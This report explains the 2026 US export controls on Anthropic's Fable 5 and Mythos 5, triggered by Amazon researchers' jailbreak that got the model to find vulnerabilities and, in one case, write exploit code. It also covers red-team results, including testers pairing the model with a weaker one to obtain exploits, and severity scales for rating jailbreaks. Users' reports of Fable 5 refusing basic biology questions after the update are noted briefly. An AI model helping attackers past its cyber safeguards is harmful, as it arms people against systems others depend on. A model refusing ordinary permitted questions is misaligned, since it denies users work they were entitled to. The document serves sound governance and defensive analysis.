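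In the third case, a cloud provider runs a closed US model in Frankfurt. This requires copying the weights to Germany, which is an export in the ordinary sense, whether or not queries also count as exports. That export would usually need no licence now. Sending the weights on to a data centre in India would be a reexport, and giving them to another company in Germany would be an in-country transfer.

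Encryption could affect whether sending a model's weights abroad counts as an export. Since 2016, BIS has not counted sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to a set standard and doesn't intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. An encrypted backup in Frankfurt can meet those conditions. It is harder for a working model to meet them, because the chips must decrypt the weights to run it. If the developer gives a person in Germany the key, the export happens then. If only a sealed area of the chip receives the key, as in confidential computing, it is less clear that anyone abroad has gained access, and the 2016 rule was not written for that situation.

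The Frankfurt provider would also have to check its customers under the November rule, which makes no exception for data centres run by US companies. A German site that supplied enough computing power to Chinese-owned firms could need a licence for its chips even if every copy of the weights was there lawfully.

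## Why did the United States put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and why did it lift them?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the model went on sale, following a report from Amazon of a bypass of its safeguards. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, once Anthropic had trained a new classifier and promised the government more access to its future models. The two sides disagreed sharply about how dangerous the bypass was.

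### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned date several times and met no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had also helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

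By Thursday, Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to give them cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior officials that day, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies, which Axios doesn't name, also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

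Accounts of Friday's events differ. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had received no earlier warning of such a threat, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account.

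The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and it required Anthropic to get an individual licence before supplying either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

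Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked Americans too. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Customers could still use the company's older models. For example, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned programming service, removed Fable 5 from its Copilot assistant that day but kept Claude Opus 4.8 and two smaller Claude models (GitHub, 2026).

### What the Amazon researchers found

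In its announcement of 30 June, Anthropic describes the Amazon finding as a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic had mentioned only a small number of minor flaws that were already known, and no exploit code. The company may have learned more in the meantime, since it said at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

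Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same things. It reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration.

If these results are right, this use of the bypass gave an attacker nothing that a weaker model wouldn't have provided. A Chinese intelligence service could have used Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it badly wanted its models back on sale. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many attempts each model needed or how much help the testers gave it. The number of attempts matters because a model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on the fiftieth.

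The tests also cover only what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's report. A bypass that lets the model find simple flaws in one program might let it find harder ones in another. Anthropic says this bypass reached only the probably harmless requests in its safety margin and exposed no ability unique to the Mythos models. An outsider would have to try the same technique on much harder targets to check that claim.

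Some outside experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because defenders need models to help them find flaws in this way. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken with the technical staff involved, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, Dawn reports. The letter is good evidence that defenders wanted the models back, but it came only two days after the order and few of the signatories are likely to have seen Amazon's report, so it is weaker evidence about the bypass.

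### The government's case

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter of 12 June but described it differently. Reuters reported that he feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws about that kind of risk. Lutnick apparently named the risk that the law requires for such restrictions but gave no facts showing that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 posed it.

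David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller explanation in a post on X that weekend. According to Nolan, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration reluctantly imposed the controls because Amodei refused. He hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release. CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon.

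Much of this case concerns how Anthropic reacted to the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A government could reasonably worry about this, because a company that dismissed such a warning might also dismiss a more serious one. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep ordinary users from getting Mythos-level help with hacking, and Amazon got past some of them within two days of release.

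However, the argument depends on whether the bypass gave access to those abilities or could have led to them. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Anthropic denies this, and Sacks's post, as reported, included no technical evidence for the claim.

The government may have had another reason to act quickly. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. That would explain the urgency and the concern about military intelligence much better than Amazon's report does. But Semafor didn't know what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

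Officials had a separate concern about Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), they thought Anthropic had given a Mythos model to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. This helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards was no new reason to restrict a model released without them.

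Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" for defence contractors. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the export controls were an attack on Anthropic specifically or extreme caution about national security. Sacks rejected any link to the Pentagon dispute. The government lifted the controls in less than three weeks, which fits his account slightly better than a campaign to punish the company.

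### What Anthropic and Amazon said

Anthropic complied with the order but objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In its statement of 12 June, it argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model whenever one is found would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they use a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

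The administration's rule may have applied to fewer models than Anthropic suggested. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. By that reasoning, a narrow jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model only if it were at least as capable as Mythos. The rule would not have covered GPT-5.5 in June, but it would cover more models as other developers caught up. If Anthropic is right that no model can resist every jailbreak, there would eventually be grounds to withdraw each of them.

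Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks because it is a large cloud provider, and that it doesn't share the details. The statement doesn't describe the bypass, confirm that Amazon reported it, or make clear who started the conversation. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, while Axios reported that Amazon called officials. Both accounts could be true, but it matters whether Amazon was answering a government's question or volunteering damaging information about a business partner in which it is a major investor.

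### Why the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 15 June the staff went to the Commerce Department, where Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined the talks. While the talks continued, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. The classifier also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99 per cent figure is Anthropic's own and covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would withstand a bypass that nobody had yet reported.

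CAISI, the federal unit that tests frontier models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's announcement gives no test results, and press coverage such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the judgement to Anthropic. Lutnick's public comment on 30 June was more restrained. Gold quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

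If CAISI did praise both sets of safeguards, that weakens the case for the original order, since the old set was the one Amazon had got around. CAISI's researchers may have meant that the safeguards were strong overall despite one gap, which is close to what Anthropic argued on 12 June.

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies listed in an annex. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so neither Anthropic nor these customers had to sort those employees by nationality any longer.

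Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about the models reaching hostile users, a danger Lutnick called "diversion risks" in his letter, because the government could decide exactly who received Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and didn't explain how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

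Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that this was "a practical interim step" but left open how companies could release new models widely. Four days later, on 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he didn't elaborate. Anthropic set out four commitments of its own when the controls ended.

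| Commitment | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Give chosen government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help |
| Sharing information | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and let it test the new safeguards |
| Joint research | Set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for government testing and research |
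| Common standards | Work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation |

The promise to share safeguards before release most directly addresses what went wrong in June. If federal testers had examined Fable 5's classifiers for longer, they might have found the same gap as Amazon before the public could use the model. They might also have missed it, as Anthropic's testers evidently did. Anthropic says those testers included the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, and spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch.

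Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a service through which researchers report security flaws to companies, and began creating a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. Researchers now have a clear place to report jailbreaks, but Anthropic's commitments don't prevent a company from contacting the White House first.

Anthropic's published commitments leave it a lot of discretion. They don't define a "significant" jailbreak, set a deadline for reporting one, or give the government a veto over releases. Anthropic's incentive to cooperate comes mainly from the June order, because the company now knows how quickly the government can take a product off the market.

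The underlying model was the same on 1 July as on 12 June, but Anthropic had changed the safeguards around Fable 5, its relations with the government had improved, and officials had had more than two weeks to examine the evidence. It isn't clear which of these mattered most. After the talks, President Trump commented on Amodei's conduct, saying "He responded very responsibly," as Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*.

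### When customers got the models back

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, and the model was working on Amazon Bedrock the same day. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese company Classmethod, records that one of its engineers got an answer from the model at about 3 a.m. Washington time. Only the US route worked in that test. Requests through the global route failed, and a newer Bedrock interface didn't recognise the model.

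Microsoft's GitHub announced on 1 July that Fable 5 was back in Copilot, in a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduces. The post doesn't establish when the model returned to Microsoft Foundry, a separate service. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says only that customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry got access "soon after" 1 July. The release notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) list two new Claude models in the weeks after the controls ended, but not the return of Fable 5.

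| Model and customers | When access returned |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, approved US organisations | After the approval of 26 June |
| Fable 5, Anthropic's own services | 1 July |
| Fable 5, Amazon Bedrock | By 1 July, with some routes still failing |
| Fable 5, GitHub Copilot | 1 July |
| Fable 5, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | Soon after 1 July, with no exact date given |
| Mythos 5, foreign Glasswing partners | Still under discussion on 1 July, with no date given |

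Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longest for access to Mythos 5. All the organisations approved on 26 June were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence under the June order to supply the model to partners abroad, but it said it was still coordinating with the government on when to do so. The government therefore kept some influence over foreign access.

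Politicians in Europe saw the shutdown as a warning about relying on American AI. Even close allies had no notice of it and no say in the decision. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it disappeared. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

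Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. The new classifier explains the coding complaints, but Anthropic designed it for cybersecurity, so the biology complaints probably had another cause.

### How serious must a jailbreak be?

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what standard he had applied. They also asked, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), whether other models had the same ability, whether his department had tested them all against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the controls. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the partial return of Mythos 5. His letter to Anthropic that day, as reported, contained no general test that other developers could use.

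Whether the recall was justified depends on the standard used. If any successful bypass of a Mythos-level model justifies a recall, the Amazon finding was enough. If the bypass must give attackers something they can't get from existing tools, Anthropic's tests suggest the finding fell short. It fell even further short if the standard requires a universal jailbreak, since nobody had found one. The government may have had secret evidence that would change these answers, but outsiders couldn't take it into account.

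Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The company and the government therefore had to argue about severity after the government had demanded a shutdown. Anthropic called the bypass narrow, while officials treated it as a threat to national security.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's new classifier blocked over 99 per cent of attempts, but neither the company nor the US government published the rate it had to reach for the model to return. If another developer's model were withdrawn, the developer wouldn't know whether blocking 95 per cent of attempts would be enough to get it back.

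## How does the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale work?

In July 2026, days after Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades jailbreaks. It had been working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is meant to let developers and governments describe a reported jailbreak in the same terms, which they couldn't do in June. It rates one technique at a time and covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to a trick that makes Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

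A scale like this assumes that some jailbreaks will always get through. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Anthropic wants to grade how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find and how much harm they could do, which such a proof doesn't cover.

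### The four axes

The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners, public exploit kits or weaker models can do the same | The output equals an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
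| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much skill and effort turns the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

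Capability gain concerns the hacking skill a jailbreak provides, while ease of weaponization concerns the skill with language models needed to use it. If only a gifted prompter can use a jailbreak, but it can produce an attack that few human experts could write, it would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. A prompt that anyone can paste in, but that yields only beginner's advice, would score the opposite way.

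Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick them out, so the model hasn't replaced the expert.

A technique scores 0 for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once somebody posts it online. A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore rise without any change to the model or the technique. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate score for techniques that an ordinary red team could find.

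### From four scores to one level

The rater first scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.

The five levels are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Mitchell's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. For CJS-0, Mitchell gives a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, which rates this low because it comes straight from ordinary tutorials.

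Anthropic's post shows the table for converting totals into levels as an image. Neither the text of the post nor Mitchell's article gives the cut-off points, so readers can't tell from the text alone which level a total of 4, for example, would receive.

The provisional level is a floor. The rater may raise it but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising a level, and allows others:

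- The jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no quick remedy, because the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with another known finding.

It isn't clear how this discretion fits with the zero rule. If a score of zero for capability gain ends the rating, a rater might be unable to raise the level. But a careful rater might want to raise it when, for example, a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools today and the developer can't fix it for a year.

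### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging component that a great many programs relied on, became public in December 2021. In an appendix to the draft, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find this flaw on different dates.

The model does the same thing in all three examples, and only the tools available to everyone else change. Two examples take place in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell at the time. The jailbreak would have given an attacker something unavailable elsewhere, so it rates as more severe. The third takes place in the present, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated CJS-0.

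The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as an example of the kind of agreed standard that AI lacks, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. It measures the severity of the flaw itself, which doesn't fall once scanners can detect it. CJS instead measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, so a level from last year may be wrong today, and each level needs a date beside it. Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment, but the draft text sets no schedule for reassessing a jailbreak.

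### An unofficial rating of the Amazon finding

Neither the draft nor Anthropic's 30 June announcement gives a CJS level for the bypass that Amazon reported in June, but readers can apply the draft's rules to estimate one unofficially.

Capability gain comes first. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models matched what Fable 5 had produced in Amazon's report. If these results hold for everything the technique can do, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0, regardless of how quickly Amazon's researchers found the technique or how many flaws it revealed.

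If the same technique could also find flaws that weaker models miss, its capability gain would be at least 1, and the rater would have to score the other axes. Breadth would probably be above 0, because Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and only a technique limited to one vulnerability must score 0. Discoverability would be 0 while the people who knew the technique kept it confidential, but that score would be hard to defend if a Chinese-linked group had already used it, as officials reportedly suspected. Ease of weaponization depends on how much prompting the researchers needed, which neither company has made public.

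CNAS described the severity of the finding as contested in late June. On the CJS scale, most of that dispute would have been about capability gain. Officials and Anthropic could have tested what this technique could get from Fable 5 that nobody could get from Claude Opus 4.8. That would have been a narrower question than whether the bypass was a "national security threat". They might still have disagreed about the answer, and a government might still want to act on a low rating.

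Anthropic has since changed what counts as a bypass. The safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, let every user look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. They still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the person searching is more likely to be an attacker. If Amazon's researchers were working from source code in June, much of what they got Fable 5 to do would be allowed on Fable 5.1 and wouldn't need a severity rating.

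### What a rating triggers

Under its June proposal, Anthropic would use the ratings to decide which reports to handle first and how forcefully to respond. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The announcement sets no response times for less severe jailbreaks.

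Anthropic's promise to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks doesn't refer to CJS levels, so it's unclear whether a CJS-2 finding would qualify. Tying the promise to CJS levels would be a simple improvement, since officials would then know which findings to expect Anthropic to report.

How outside researchers disclose a jailbreak can affect its rating. Reporting it to Anthropic through the HackerOne programme, without publishing it, keeps the discoverability score down. Posting the technique first raises the score and probably gets a faster response, so Anthropic would have to handle private reports promptly to keep researchers from going public to get its attention.

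None of the four axes directly measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, even though Anthropic's example of the worst class depends on this. A rater could account for it only by using discretion to raise the level.

The security industry has had the same problem with CVSS. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. It cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. Security teams have therefore added other tools, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. In its directive BOD 26-04, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision method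 that considers more of the circumstances.

The risk from a jailbreak depends partly on what the model can access. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems. The same jailbreak could embarrass the company if used on the chatbot and shut it down if used on the agent. A CJS level describes the technique in general, so a company that uses Fable 5 would still have to work out its own risk.

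### Has Anthropic used the scale?

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats the four axes and states that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. It describes such a jailbreak as easy to discover, easy to weaponize and universal, on a model that greatly helps attackers.

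The card's cyber section gives no CJS level for any individual finding. Readers learn that Anthropic knew of no jailbreaks at the top of the scale, but not how many CJS-3 jailbreaks it had found, if any.

Anthropic had findings it could have rated on the scale. Trajectory Labs, a company it hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible bypasses. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic decided that one was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers obtained separate pieces of help that were each allowed. Six of those led to no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got an exploit only by using a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps.

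Anthropic writes that it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. If they can, the capability gain is zero and all four findings are CJS-0. For the Amazon finding, Anthropic ran the other models and reported the results, but here it gives only an expectation. The four cases also show why the scale can be hard to apply. The weaker model alone might fail, and Fable 5.1 alone did fail, yet the two together succeeded. The right comparison is between the pair and the weaker model alone, and the card reports no such test.

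Other testers had less success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and couldn't produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for information in 200 conversations, half about harmful topics and half about dual-use ones, and got useful answers in two, both dual-use. These results are good evidence that jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 are hard to find, but little evidence of how severe a successful one would be, because a model that is hard to jailbreak can still give a great deal of help to someone who succeeds.

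### Can exponential scores be added?

Adding the axis scores can be consistent with Anthropic's statement that each level is several times worse than the last, if the axes also use an exponential scale.

If each extra point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same number, *k*, then a jailbreak with a total score of *S* has a danger proportional to *k*<sup>*S*</sup>, so adding points has the same effect as multiplying dangers. This is sensible because a technique that works on three times as many targets, and that three times as many people can use, could do about nine times as much harm.

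Adding the scores makes sense only if a point on any axis multiplies the danger by about the same amount. A hypothetical jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, so both get the same provisional level whatever the cut-off points are. If every point triples the danger, both have a danger of 3⁴, or 81, and the equal rating is right. But if a point of capability gain multiplies the danger by five and a point on any other axis only doubles it, the first jailbreak has a danger of 5⁴, or 625, and the second has a danger of 5 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 40. The two then get the same level even though the first is more than 15 times as dangerous.

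The draft's text gives no evidence about how much a point is worth on each axis. A rater who thinks the total understates the danger can raise the level. One reason Anthropic gives for doing so is a narrow jailbreak that yields one devastating flaw. But a rater can't lower the level when the total overstates the danger, because the total sets a floor. The floor is cautious, but it could lead developers to spend time on the wrong reports and block more harmless requests than necessary.

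0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scale from a programme that rewards people for reporting AI flaws, discloses its weights more openly than CJS but can score a harmless tactic above a dangerous one. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The share of tested AI vendors whose models the tactic affects makes up 25 per cent of the score, and the share of tested models makes up 15 per cent. How flexibly the tactic works across subjects and how dangerous its outputs are make up 30 per cent each. A tactic that works on one vendor in five and one model in five, with the highest possible scores for flexibility and danger, gets 10 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.8. A tactic that works on every model and every subject but produces nothing dangerous gets 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.3 + 0), or 7.0. Anthropic checks for a capability gain before it adds anything, which is the best feature of the arithmetic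 in its draft. The second tactic would therefore be CJS-0.

### A baseline that moves

Like Amazon's capability threshold, the zero rule depends on what other companies release. If a competitor publishes an open-weight model that easily finds the same flaws as a jailbroken Fable 5, the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, even if Anthropic hasn't fixed it.

This is correct as a measure of added risk. An attacker who can download the other model doesn't need to jailbreak Fable 5, so blocking the technique would inconvenience Anthropic's customers with no benefit. The Frontier Model Forum noted in its February 2026 report on cyber risk that an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later. With a fixed baseline, the scale would eventually class routine security work as a critical threat.

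However, the scale can't measure a general rise in danger. If five developers release equally capable models in the same year, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can do with the other four. Each jailbreak could get a low rating even as attackers as a group become far stronger over that year. CJS was designed to rate single findings, so someone else would have to track the overall danger.

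The draft is also unclear about which tools belong in the baseline. Anthropic refers to scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", and its June post adds weaker AI models. Anthropic doesn't explain whether another company's model counts if it would give the same help only after being jailbroken too. If such models count, two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model to justify rating its own jailbreak at zero. Counting only what a model does with its safeguards on would prevent this. Anthropic's published results for the Amazon finding don't show whether the other models refused at first or needed special prompting.

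Time and effort matter as well. Two tools may both find a flaw, one in a minute and the other after a week of expert work. Anthropic gives a high score to a jailbreak that significantly accelerates experts, so a rater shouldn't record zero merely because a slower method exists. To judge this fairly, the rater would need to know whether each tool succeeded, how long it took, and how many attempts it needed.

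### Anthropic as its own judge

The draft lets the developer that receives a jailbreak report score it without outside approval. Anthropic has good reasons to prefer a low score, because a high one could mean emergency work, more false alarms for customers and, after the events of June, a risk of losing the product.

The floor rule stops a developer from lowering the level after scoring, but it offers less protection than it appears to because the developer also chooses the scores. A developer that wants a low rating can score capability gain as zero, and then the other scores don't count.

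Anthropic was making judgements of this kind before the draft came out. After a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company examined his examples. SecurityWeek reported its conclusion that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, which gave no meaningful help to anyone wanting to cause harm. That conclusion may well be right, but Anthropic itself decided which outputs were genuine, which public sources to compare them with and whether the difference mattered.

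An honest developer can also miss weaknesses. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights Anthropic's voluntary disclosure that one of its classifiers had a gap the company didn't notice for eleven months. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, not cyber, but it shows that a rating system run by the developer covers only the weaknesses the developer knows about.

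Publishing the four scores and the reasons for them would help considerably. For example, if Anthropic reported a capability gain of zero and listed the weaker models it had tried, another laboratory could repeat the test. Anthropic could share the details privately with a government tester if publishing them would help attackers. The Fable 5.1 card includes some of this evidence but not the scores.

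Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies under assessment will have the same credibility problem as a software maker that scores its own flaws. It proposes moving the scale to an existing body, ideally OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software security risks. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, now at version 0.8, which covers many kinds of AI flaw besides jailbreaks. The writer has an interest in the proposal, as he acknowledges, because he is a founding member of that project. Its founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS. Moving the scale to OWASP would give outsiders more say over the rules, but it wouldn't by itself change who scores each jailbreak.

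## How does the Frontier Model Forum rate jailbreaks, and can outsiders check the ratings?

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026, about four months after Anthropic's CJS draft. Like CJS, it covers only jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum still plans to test it on different jailbreaks, and anyone can comment on it until 21 December, according to Kumari's *Explained* (2026). Until then, the Forum advises against relying on it, as Ferreira reported in November.

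### Severity and likelihood

The rater scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components. Capability gain is what the jailbreak unlocks, and capability scope is how broad or powerful the unlocked ability is. Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak. Ease of discovery is how easily others can find and reproduce it.

The framework groups these scores into severity and likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. Severity presumably covers capability gain and scope, and likelihood the two measures of ease. Likelihood here isn't an estimate of how probable an attack is, because a jailbreak could be easy to find and use even if no criminal were interested in it.

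Capability gain contributes to the rating and also limits it, so a jailbreak that unlocks a great deal can't get a very low rating, and one that unlocks very little can't get a very high one.

| | CJS scale (July 2026 draft) | Jailbreak Rating Framework (version 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for capability gain | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 |
| How the scores combine | The rater adds all four | The rater groups them into severity and likelihood, then combines the two |
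| Effect of capability gain on the result | A zero ends the scoring at CJS-0 | It sets a floor and a ceiling |
| Raising the result | The rater may raise it at discretion | The capability-gain ceiling limits it |

Suppose somebody posts a prompt online that gets a model to adapt public attack tools to many kinds of computer system. The prompt works on the first try, but it saves a beginner only a few hours and doesn't help an expert. If all four CJS axes run from 0 to 4, this jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other three, for a total of 13 out of 16. A jailbreak that does an expert's work could score 4 for capability gain and 3 on each of the others, which also totals 13. Both would get the same provisional CJS level, although the second is far more worrying.

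Under the Forum's framework, the posted prompt would score 1 for capability gain and 3 on everything else. Its likelihood would be as high as possible, but the ceiling set by its capability gain score would limit its rating. If that ceiling were medium, for example, the prompt could never be rated high, however many people used it.

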